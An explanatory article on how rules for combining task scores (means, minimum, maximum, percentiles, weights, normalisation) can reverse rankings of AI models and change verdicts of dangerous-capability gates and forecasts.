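# How the rule for combining test scores changes verdicts on AI capability and safety

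## From many task scores to one verdict

AI developers, academic researchers and government institutes test AI models on collections of tasks, which range from exam questions to simulated cyberattacks. A task suite is a collection whose results people report or judge together. A model's score profile is its full list of results on the suite, before anyone combines them. A profile can hold dozens of numbers, but most readers want one answer from it, such as which of two models is better or whether a model has become capable enough in some dangerous field to need extra safeguards. An aggregation rule is the procedure for getting that answer from the profile. Two people can apply different rules to the same scores and reach opposite verdicts without either making an arithmetic error.

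The usual rule for combining a language model's test scores is to average them. Early machine-learning leaderboards each covered one task, such as labelling the photographs in the ImageNet dataset. Then Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine English-language tasks and ranked systems by the plain average of the task scores. They wanted to favour models that carry linguistic knowledge from one task to another. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and also reported an average. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, still describe the arithmetic mean as the prevailing approach.

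### The levels at which scores combine

A final score usually takes several rounds of combining, starting within a single task. Language models give different outputs on different runs, so testers often repeat a task and need a rule for combining the attempts. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, gives the mean as the default. Users can switch to the median, the maximum, or a rule that counts a task as solved only after a set number of successes. A model that succeeds once in ten tries gets 0.1 under the mean and 1 under the maximum.

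Published figures depend on this choice. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the newest models from each developer solved 55% of a private set of hacking challenges, with a challenge counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The average success rate across attempts must have been lower, unless the models succeeded on all ten attempts at every challenge they solved.

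The next steps combine task scores into domain scores, and domain scores into an overall score. MMLU has all of these levels, with questions grouped into 57 subjects, subjects grouped into four broad disciplines, and one overall average. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 40.8% in the humanities, 50.4% in social science, 36.7% in science and mathematics, and 48.8% in a category for other subjects, including medicine and business. The plain average of these scores is 44.2%, but Hendrycks and colleagues report 43.9% because their average gives the disciplines different weights.

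A gap of 0.3 points hardly matters, but the same choice can matter a great deal when tasks differ in size. GLUE's smallest test set, on identifying what a pronoun refers to, has 146 examples. Its largest, on judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, has 391,000. If Wang and colleagues had pooled all the examples into one success rate, the Quora task would have supplied about 92% of the result and the pronoun task almost nothing. They averaged the task scores instead, so each task supplies one ninth. Inspect computes the overall figure over all samples by default, but users can set it to average the group figures.

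The order of multiplying and averaging can also change the result. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy. Its main score multiplies several components within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose there are two components, and a model scores 1 and 0 on one task, then 0 and 1 on another. Multiplying first gives 0 on both tasks and an average of 0. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each component and a product of 0.25, so the model gets credit for a combination of abilities it never showed on any single task.

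Faults in individual test scores also carry into the combined score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, the model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on one benchmark when software extracted the answer from the model's written output. It scored 86.6% on the same questions when the software instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. A reader who sees only the average for a suite of tests cannot tell which of these two scores went into it.

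### The basic rules

We write s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for a model's scores on n tasks, all on one scale where higher means more capable.

- The **arithmetic mean** is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.
- The **weighted mean** is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Equal weights give back the arithmetic mean.
- The **geometric mean** is (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n), for scores that are not negative. A single zero makes the whole result zero.
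- The **minimum** is the lowest of the n scores and the **maximum** is the highest.
- For the **p-th percentile**, sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 1 + (n − 1) × p/100, interpolating between neighbours if the position is not a whole number. The 50th percentile is the median. Other conventions exist, and on small suites they can give slightly different answers.
- For the **trimmed mean**, sort the scores, drop the k lowest and the k highest, and take the arithmetic mean of the n − 2k that remain.

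Ranking-based rules discard the sizes of the scores and keep only which model beat which on each task. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) call these rules ordinal and call rules that depend on the sizes cardinal.

Choosing the tasks in a suite already produces a kind of weighted mean, since a task left out has a weight of zero. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this choice on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. They averaged the scores of more than 55 models over every possible subset of the suite's eight tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first.

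### Three models and three winners

The tasks need not change for the winner to change. Take three invented models and five tasks, each scored from 0 to 100:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Minimum | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 90 | 60 | 10 | **70** | 10 | 60 |
| B | 66 | 65 | 64 | 63 | 62 | 64 | **62** | 63 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 25 | 66 | 25 | **72** |

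Model A has the highest mean. It beats B by 29, 30 and 26 points on the first three tasks and loses by 3 and 52 on the other two, so it leads B by 30 points in total, or six per task. On the minimum, B wins easily and A comes last. The 25th percentile of five scores is the second-lowest score, and C leads on that measure with 72.

These reversals arise because the rules differ in compensability, the extent to which a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. The mean allows full compensation, since a point gained on any task cancels a point lost on another. The minimum allows none, so A's result would still be 10 if its three best scores rose to 100. A percentile rule ignores a fixed share of the lowest scores, however low they are. C wins under this rule because its 25 doesn't affect the result, rather than because its higher scores make up for it, and C would still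 have 72 if the 25 fell to zero.

The geometric mean reverses the arithmetic order, giving B 64.0, C 61.0 and A 54.6, because a very low score lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. Doubling the weight of the fifth task also puts B first, with 63.7 against 60.0 for A and 59.2 for C. A trimmed mean, which drops each model's highest and lowest scores, raises A to 81.7, its best result under any of the averages, because it excludes A's score of 10.

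That last result is sensible if A's 10 is noise, but if it reflects a real inability, trimming removes the most useful number in the row. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating models that turn text into numerical vectors, compared the mean, the median and a trimmed mean that discards the top and bottom 10% of values. The median agreed best with the reference ranking on 9 of 11 datasets, because a few text pairs with extreme scores had distorted the mean. Those extremes were noise, so it was right to reduce their influence.

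Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, trace the disagreement to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. If each task is treated as a member of society, the mean is the utilitarian standard, which maximises the total, and the minimum is the egalitarian one, which depends only on the worst-off member. They doubt that compensation, letting a high score on one task offset a low score on another, is legitimate as a general principle, and complain that benchmark designers have adopted it without saying so.

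Dehghani and colleagues object to averaging for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that it sets up a model to fail if it does badly on even one task, and so favours all-rounders over specialists that a user might prefer. Both complaints can be correct, because the effect of one bad score depends on how close the competitors are. A's leads on other tasks are large enough to outweigh a very bad score. On the GLUE leaderboard that Rofin and colleagues analysed, the top two systems averaged 91.18 and 91.07. Over nine tasks, that gap amounts to about one point on one task, so a single poor result is enough to lose first place.

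Models A, B and C were constructed so that different rules would rank them differently, but the rankings of real models often change little. *ATLAS* (2026), a test suite for work with very long texts, combines its three category scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of its 26 models by more than three places. On GLUE, Rofin and colleagues found the same seven systems at the top under the arithmetic and geometric means, but the two full rankings of 30 systems agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would be perfect agreement).

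Lopsided profiles like A's do occur, though. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU overall, but its subject scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and guessing would have scored 25%.

### When a high score is bad news

So far a high score has been good news, and a cautious reader who fears hidden weaknesses has had reason to look at the minimum. In dangerous-capability evaluations, a high score is bad news, so the cautious reader has reason to look at the maximum. These evaluations test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into the control systems of a power company. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed using them to decide whether to go on training a model, whether to release it, and how tightly to guard it. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation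 Useful?*, define an evaluation suite as a set of evaluations meant to inform one particular decision about risk. They also want experts to agree in advance on a capability threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous.

Suppose the table above holds the results of five such tests, and the threshold is 90. The cautious summary is now the maximum, which is 95 for A, 80 for C and 66 for B, so only A has crossed the threshold. A's mean is 70, which is below the threshold. The minimum is even more misleading. A looks the safest of the three because its lowest score is 10, and B looks the most dangerous even though it never scores above 66.

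If a model's safety margin on a task is 100 − s, its smallest margin is 100 minus its largest score, so a cautious reader judges the model by its largest score. Percentiles reverse in the same way, so the 25th percentile of the margins corresponds to the 75th percentile of the scores. Here that is the second-highest score, which is 95 for A, 78 for C and 65 for B.

Another reason to prefer the maximum is that someone who wants to misuse a model will use it for what it does well. A's failure on the fifth task doesn't prevent harm from the capability it showed on the first. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that the model itself applies them harmfully. They add that the most dangerous scenarios will combine several capabilities, and in those cases one high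 score may not be enough.

Companies have written gates into their policies, which are rules that allow or block a step depending on test results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy matched capability levels with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

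OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each field it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction alone. Meeting one condition is enough, just as one high score is enough under a rule that takes the maximum. However, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and an internal advisory group weighs the results with other evidence before it recommends a decision to the company's leadership.

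OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, High in cybersecurity, not Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had not established that Astra met either condition, but it tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

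## Matching the rule to the decision

OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work on Astra makes sense if overlooking a real danger would do far more harm than a needless delay. The same reasoning can often settle which aggregation rule to use. The decision-maker lists the possible actions, estimates the loss from each one in each possible state of the world, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss (the average loss weighted by probability).

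### Choosing a model for known work

A company may know what mix of tasks it will use a model on. If a share wᵢ of its queries belongs to task i, and the model succeeds on a fraction sᵢ of those queries, the expected share of successes is w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. This is the mean of the task scores, weighted by each task's share of the queries.

Suppose the scores of models A, B and C in the earlier table are success rates, and the company gives some share of its work to task 5 and divides the rest evenly among the other four tasks. A succeeds most often if task 5 makes up less than about 28% of the work, B succeeds most often if it makes up more, and C never comes first.

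The rule is still a weighted sum when some errors do more harm than others. If a success on task i gains Vᵢ and an error loses Lᵢ, the expected value per query is the sum of wᵢ(Vᵢ + Lᵢ)sᵢ, minus a constant that is the same for every model. Each task's weight is its share of queries multiplied by its stakes, Vᵢ + Lᵢ. A task that supplies 1% of the queries, with stakes 100 times as high as elsewhere, has about as much weight as all the other tasks together.

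Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, also put a price on delay and on declining to answer. They compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary models on hard mathematics questions. When delay cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent, but that threshold rose to $10 when delay cost $10 a minute.

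*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for errors on each of 15,000 questions. Half the questions have an answer, and a model should decline the other half, for instance because they rest on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, the most of 20 models, compared with 61.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility score, 0.823 compared with 0.730 for Sol.

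The utility score's weighting explains only part of that reversal. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 91.9% of the questions it should have declined and Sol declined 62.4%, so a plain average of the two accuracies also puts Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of Sol. But that average ranks an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, first, while the utility score ranks it third.

### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Some work is worth nothing unless every step succeeds. An agent that handles refunds, for example, has to identify the customer, find the order and pay the right amount. The relevant measure is the probability that every step succeeds, which can't be calculated from the scores for the separate steps alone. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in 90% of cases when they fail on the same cases, but in only 80% when they never fail on the same case.

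The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the limits when nobody knows how the failures overlap. For n steps or routes with success probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

- **Every step succeeds:** the probability is at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest pᵢ.
- **At least one route succeeds:** the probability is at least the largest pᵢ, and at most p₁ + … + pₙ, or 1 if that is larger.

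A chain of steps can't succeed more often than its weakest step. It succeeds least often when no two steps fail on the same case, because the failure rates then add up. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a chain can reach either limit, so only further information can narrow the range.

The minimum is therefore the highest possible success rate for a chain of tasks. It can justify rejecting a model, but not guaranteeing its reliability. Model B's minimum is 62, so a chain of its five tasks would succeed at most 62% of the time. If the steps were independent, the chain would succeed about 11% of the time. Without that assumption, the rate could be as low as zero.

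The floor is 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, so for a fixed number of steps it depends only on the arithmetic mean of their success rates. A buyer who wants a guarantee can therefore use the mean, but with a much stricter pass mark. To guarantee 95% success over five steps, the steps must average 99%. With four steps at 75% each, the guarantee is worthless, because the chain could succeed anywhere from 0% to 75% of the time.

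People often assume that steps succeed independently because they can then multiply the probabilities to get a single number. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the product falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats that figure as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and errors can depend on one another.

Multiplying the pass rates for individual steps can greatly underestimate success on the whole task. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent requests to software services, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when it attempted each one separately. If the segments were independent, it would succeed on about 35% of 20-segment tasks, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from lenient grading, since the grading of long tasks doesn't recheck every intermediate result. Successes are also correlated,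 because a model that handles the early segments in one simulated environment tends to handle the later ones too.

Correlation of this kind helps a chain but weakens a backup. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions with pairs of agents. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Suppose each copy fails 39% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 15% of the time. With 90% overlap, both fail about 37% of the time, so adding the second copy barely lowers the failure rate. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no further detectable difference.

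The same bounds apply to attackers. If an attacker can choose among several routes, the chance that at least one works is no lower than the chance for the best route. This supports the any-task rule, which counts a danger threshold as crossed if at least one task score reaches it. If an attacker must complete every step, the chance of success is no higher than the chance for the hardest step, unless a person or another tool can help with that step.

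*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines both structures in a model of cyberattacks. An attacker may get in through phishing or a software flaw, and must then complete every later stage. The model multiplies the stage probabilities, but each one is conditional on success at the earlier stages, so the stages don't have to be independent. Separate tests of each skill don't measure those conditional probabilities.

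### Gates and early warnings

A deployment gate can go wrong in two ways. A miss lets a dangerous model through, and a false alarm blocks a safe one. Let M be the extra loss from a miss and F the extra loss from a false alarm, each compared with the right decision. If the model is dangerous with probability p, releasing it has an expected loss of pM and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Blocking is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

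p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the gate should block when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, it should block above 1/101, or about 1%. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so no one has to estimate the loss from a catastrophe in dollars.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version, in which correct decisions can have costs too. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Doctors have an equivalent formula for the probability of disease above which they should treat a patient. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

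The formula needs a probability of danger, which a test score does not provide on its own. Suppose evaluators start with a 2% probability that a model is dangerous, and 520 test prompts then produce no harmful output. According to calculations by Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the probability of danger falls only to about 1.5% if a dangerous model would produce harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. A gate set at 1% would still block the model. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the probability falls to about 0.15%, and the model passes.

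Most gates cover several dangers. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability that at least one danger is real lies between the largest of the separate probabilities and their sum. Ten equally harmful dangers at 0.3% each would pass a 1% gate individually, but the probability that at least one is real could be as high as 3%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a similar result for expected losses that may overlap, and treats the sum as the safe figure when the overlap is unknown. Neither result supports averaging over dangers, since adding a test of a harmless skill that the model fails would lower the average without reducing the danger.

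The same formula applies to early warnings, but F is small if an alarm leads only to more testing. When a missed warning is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, the alarm should go off at a probability of about 0.1%, on evidence too weak to justify a block. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress instead of modeling specific routes to harm.

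### Forecasts

A forecaster's loss is the error in predicting later results, so the natural choice is the summary that has predicted best on past models. Its weights don't have to reflect how much each task matters. If every model scores zero on a test of bioweapons knowledge, the test can't help predict which models will do better later, however serious the subject. A trivial puzzle may deserve a large weight if scores on it rise early. The loss also affects which number to report. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating by the same amount, the best forecast is the 90th percentile of the predicted outcomes.

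*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes an overall score that penalises uneven abilities. GPT-5 gets 58% on the plain mean of ten cognitive abilities and 24% on the stricter score. Fourati argues that the lower figure better fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence for a forecaster, because percentages on different tests can be close by coincidence. A better check would compare how well the two scores predict results across many models.

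| Decision | Loss to avoid | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Model choice | Failed queries, priced by their stakes | Mean weighted by use and stakes |
| Reliability guarantee | Any failed step | 1 minus the sum of the failure rates; the minimum is only a ceiling |
| Deployment gate | Misses (M) and false alarms (F) | Block if the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M) |
| Early warning | Late preparation and wasted effort | The same formula with a smaller F; watch the highest scores |
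| Forecast | Error in predicting later results | Weights that predicted best on past models |

### Trade-offs and disputed losses

Multi-criteria decision theory, for which Fourati cites Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, calls a rule compensatory if it lets strengths offset weaknesses. A weighted mean is compensatory in a strict sense, because the gain on one task needed to offset a one-point loss on another is the same whatever the scores. This suits the buyer with separate queries, for whom one more success is equally useful however the other queries turn out, but not a chain, where improving the first step from 50% to 60% doesn't help if the second step always fails.

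A trade-off can also be morally or legally illegitimate. Srivastava holds that no business benefit can justify an exception to a categorical prohibition, and that a small expected loss doesn't make an irreversible harm acceptable. Someone who accepts this will first rule out the prohibited options, then minimise expected loss among the rest.

Even where trade-offs are legitimate, people disagree about how large the losses are. Zellinger and Thomson put the price of an error in medical diagnosis at about $1,000, but their worked calculation gives $333. That calculation counts malpractice payouts, so it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. Developers and the public can also weigh losses differently. If the public's loss from a miss is 100 times the loss from a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss from a miss, the developer's threshold is 9% and the public's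 is 1%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes a similar split over when to require audits, since some parties would rather accept needless audits than let dangerous systems escape scrutiny.

Doctors have had a formula of this kind for decades, but Djulbegovic and colleagues report that few use it, because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Their revised version includes how the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease.

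People who disagree about losses can still agree on a decision. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, and find that the best model often stays the same. The same approach works for a gate. At a 5% probability of danger, blocking is right whenever a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who put the ratio at 50 and people who put it at 1,000 can agree to block.

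Agreeing on the probability may be harder. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that many cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence. It proposes Bayesian networks, which combine several kinds of evidence into one probability. These networks still need inputs, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative and found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons.

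One test suite also often has to serve several decisions. Suppose the five tasks in the earlier table are hacking tests. A security firm that uses the five skills equally to find flaws in its own systems should choose model A, but a gate set at 90 would stop A. Neither the firm nor the people applying the gate can work out the number they need from the other's summary, so developers should publish the score on every task.

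Finally, published scores rarely give the probability of success on the work in question. Anterola and colleagues estimate hacking ability using a simulated company network, and caution that their estimate doesn't directly measure how often real attacks would succeed. Scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed. Counting a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds is reasonable when assessing an attacker who can keep trying, but it would mislead a buyer who needs the first attempt to work.

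## Putting scores on one scale and setting the weights

A score of 40% may be excellent on a test of writing software and poor on a multiple-choice exam, where guessing alone can earn 25%. Anyone who averages the two raw scores is also choosing how much each test counts, often without noticing. Statisticians who rank countries have the same problem. In the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, two steps come before averaging. Normalisation puts the scores on a common scale, and weighting sets how much each one counts.

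### Guessing, ceilings and open-ended scales

If a model can get a share g of the answers right by guessing, the usual correction for a score s is

(s − g) / (1 − g).

Guessing now earns 0 and a perfect score still earns 1. On MMLU, where each question has four options, GPT-3's overall 43.9% becomes 25.2%. Its 69% on US foreign policy becomes 58.7%, and its 26% on college chemistry becomes 1.3%.

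The correction can change a ranking because it widens score differences more on some tests than on others. It doubles every difference on a true-or-false test and leaves scores on an open-ended test unchanged. Suppose one model scores 80% on a true-or-false test and 62% on an open-ended one, while a second model scores 88% and 52%. The first model has the higher raw mean, 71 against 70. After the correction, the second model leads by 64 to 61.

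A model that only guesses will often score a little below g, which makes its corrected score negative. Keeping the negative number is better when taking an arithmetic mean. Raising it to zero would remove the effect of bad luck but not of good luck, so pure guessers would have positive scores on average.

Ceilings are a problem at the other end of the scale, because a test that every leading model has nearly mastered can't separate those models. One remedy is to drop the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, removed the science exam GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index for this reason. Another remedy is to keep only the hard questions. CritPt, a test of research-level physics, has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that counts only 40. The company left out the 30 that seven leading models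 had solved in all five attempts. A ten-problem lead is worth 14 points out of 100 on the full set and 25 on the hard subset. The drawback is that the index no longer reflects differences in how many of the easier 30 problems weaker models can solve.

Some scores have no ceiling. Elo ratings, for example, rate competitors by their results in head-to-head comparisons, and Artificial Analysis uses them for AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. To fit a rating into the index, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A lead of 100 Elo points then becomes 5 points out of 100. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the lead would become 10 points, which has the same effect as doubling the test's weight for models whose scores aren't cut off. Ratings also drift as new models join the comparison, so the company freezes each model's rating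 when it adds the model to the index.

When tasks are scored on different scales, averaging the raw scores can let one task decide the ranking. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) give an invented example in *What are the best systems?*, with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. The totals are 16.72 for system A, 19.61 for B and 20.23 for C, so A wins. But A beats C by 5 points on the third task, where scores run from 10 to 15, while on most of the other tasks all the scores are below 3. Without the third task, the order reverses to C, B, A.

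The OECD handbook describes several ways of avoiding this, including:

- **Min–max:** (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which runs from 0 for the worst competitor to 1 for the best.
- **Standard score:** (s − mean) / standard deviation, which gives every task the same spread.
- **Ratio to a reference:** s / r, where r is the score of some chosen competitor.

Min–max scaling and standard scores both depend on which other models are in the comparison. If three models score 80, 85 and 90 on a task, min–max turns the scores into 0, 0.5 and 1. Add a fourth model that scores 10, and the same three models get 0.875, 0.94 and 1. The gap between the best and worst of the original three has shrunk to an eighth, so the task now does much less to separate them in the combined score. Fixed endpoints, such as the 500 and 2,500 that Artificial Analysis uses for Elo, avoid this problem. Standard scores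 also magnify small differences that may be noise when all the models perform almost equally well on a task.

### How the reference can choose the winner

Dividing by a reference looks harmless, because it only restates each score as a multiple of someone else's. But take two models and two tasks, with raw scores of (10, 40) for model 1 and (20, 25) for model 2:

| Scores divided by | Model 1 | Mean | Model 2 | Mean | Higher mean |
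|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's scores | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0.625) | 1.31 | Model 2 |
| Model 2's scores | (0.5, 1.6) | 1.05 | (1, 1) | 1 | Model 1 |

Each model loses when its own scores are the reference, because dividing a task's scores by the reference score r has the same effect as dividing the task's weight by r. Using model 1's scores gives the tasks weights of 80% and 20%, and using model 2's gives them about 56% and 44%. Model 2 has the higher weighted mean whenever the first task's weight is above 60%, so it wins when model 1's scores are the reference and loses when its own are.

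Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, made this point about computer speed tests and recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. Dividing a task's scores by r changes every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Here model 2's geometric mean is 1.12 times model 1's under either reference.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the time a computer takes to finish its work. Smith reused an example from Fleming and Wallace, in which processor Y takes 10 seconds on one program and 80 on another, and processor X takes 20 and 40. With the programs weighted 60% and 40%, Y averages 38 seconds and X averages 28, but the weighted geometric means are 23.0 for Y and 26.4 for X. Y is the slowest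 of the example's three processors by average time, but the geometric mean ranks it as the fastest.

Smith's solution is to combine the raw results first and divide by a reference afterwards, if at all. For the two models above, the raw means are 25 and 22.5, so model 1 stays ahead whatever number divides both. This works only if the raw scores share a meaningful unit. Seconds can be added, and so can success rates on queries that a company will send, but an Elo rating can't be added to a percentage.

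Even when scores share a unit, their arithmetic mean can rank systems in the wrong order. Smith compares a computer that finishes one program in 1 second and an equally large one in 1,000 seconds with another that takes 20 seconds for each. The first takes 25 times as long in total, yet the arithmetic mean of its two speeds is ten times as high. The harmonic mean of the speeds gives the correct order. Averaging the number of tasks an AI agent completes per hour can cause the same error.

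The geometric mean of success rates is harder to interpret than the arithmetic mean, which is the expected share of successes. It treats a rise from 1% to 2% as equal to a rise from 50% to 100%. The ranking it gives doesn't depend on the choice of reference, but it does depend on where zero lies. Suppose the second task in the example is a five-option exam. After correction for guessing, model 1 scores 25 on it and model 2 scores 6.25. The geometric means are then 15.8 and 11.2, so model 1 wins.

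The United Nations Development Programme adopted the geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010. The index combines life expectancy, education and income, each scaled between a chosen minimum and maximum. It uses the logarithm of income because extra income matters less the more a country already has. Under the old arithmetic mean, a country with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three parts would score 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three. Under the geometric mean, the first country would score 0.62. The change also made the choice of maximum less important, since a higher maximum for one part lowers every country's result by the same percentage. The choice of minimum still matters, as it does with the guessing rate.

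Because the new formula, a geometric mean, responds to percentage changes, a small rise in income can offset a large loss in another score when a country's income score is very low. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Martin Ravallion objected that the revision had greatly reduced the implicit value of longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones. A poor country's index could rise with modest economic growth even while its life expectancy fell.

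### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are the usual default, but they are still a choice, and the result depends on what is weighted equally. In a suite with eight hacking tests and two biology tests, hacking makes up 80% of the total if each test has equal weight, but 50% if each field does.

A buyer can instead weight tests according to how they plan to use the model. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for several professions, with weights that reflect how often each ability comes up in that field's tasks. The indexes use largely the same tests. AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether an agent can complete workflows across business software, counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations and 5% of the one for law.

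Weights based on frequency alone ignore how much harm an error can do. Avoiding invented answers counts for 15% of the legal and finance indexes but only 10% of the healthcare index, where the errors include made-up drug doses. A hospital that multiplied frequency by the severity of an error might well choose a higher weight.

Weights can also come from expert judgment. In one method from the OECD handbook, each expert distributes a fixed budget of points over the indicators. The handbook warns that people usually think of weights as measures of importance, but in a weighted mean they determine how much a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. If one task has a weight of 30% and another 10%, gaining one point on the first makes up for losing three on the second. An expert who calls the first task "three times as important" may not intend that trade-off.

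Small disagreements between experts about weights can change which model wins. If the fifth task in the earlier table has weight w and the other tasks share the rest equally, model A scores 85 − 75w and model B scores 64.5 − 2.5w. Raising w from 20% to just above 28.3% therefore puts B ahead, so an expert who chose 25% would prefer A and one who chose 30% would prefer B.

For dangerous capabilities, the natural weights are estimates of harm. These are better than equal weights if one skill could do far more damage than another, but a low score can still offset a high one. Suppose the five tasks are hacking tests and the first involves ten times as much potential harm as each of the others. Model A's weighted mean is then 86, below a threshold of 90, even though A scores 95 on the first task. Safety scores similarly depend on how much weight is given to refusing harmful requests relative to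 helping with harmless ones.

Weights can also reflect how far a score can be trusted. Developers can tune models to tests whose questions and answers are public, so Artificial Analysis has moved weight towards tests that keep their questions, answers or both private. These tests made up 20% of its index in June 2026 and 60% in October. Capability indexes used to forecast progress estimate their weights from data.

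### Declared and effective weights

The declared weight of a task is the number in the formula. Its effective weight is the influence it really has on the combined score, and the two can be far apart. One way to measure effective weight uses the variance of the combined score S across models. Task i's share of that variance is

wᵢ × Cov(sᵢ, S) / Var(S),

where Cov(sᵢ, S) is the covariance between the task's scores and the combined scores. The shares add up to 1.

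Suppose two uncorrelated tasks have equal declared weights, and the standard deviation across models is 20 points on the first and 5 on the second. The first task then supplies 94% of the variance in the combined score and the second 6%. Giving them equal influence would require declared weights of 20% and 80%. A saturated test, on which models' scores barely differ, can therefore have a large declared weight and almost no effect on the ranking.

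When two tasks measure nearly the same ability, that ability affects the combined score out of proportion to its weight. Suppose a suite has three tasks with equal weights and equal spread. Two always give the same scores, and the third is uncorrelated with them. The duplicated ability has two thirds of the weight but accounts for 80% of the variance in the combined score. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, and suggests dropping one of two closely correlated indicators or lowering their weights.

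A task's share can be negative if the models that score well overall do badly on it, as with the fifth task in the table of models A, B and C. The measure is limited because the shares depend on which models are compared and would change if another model were added.

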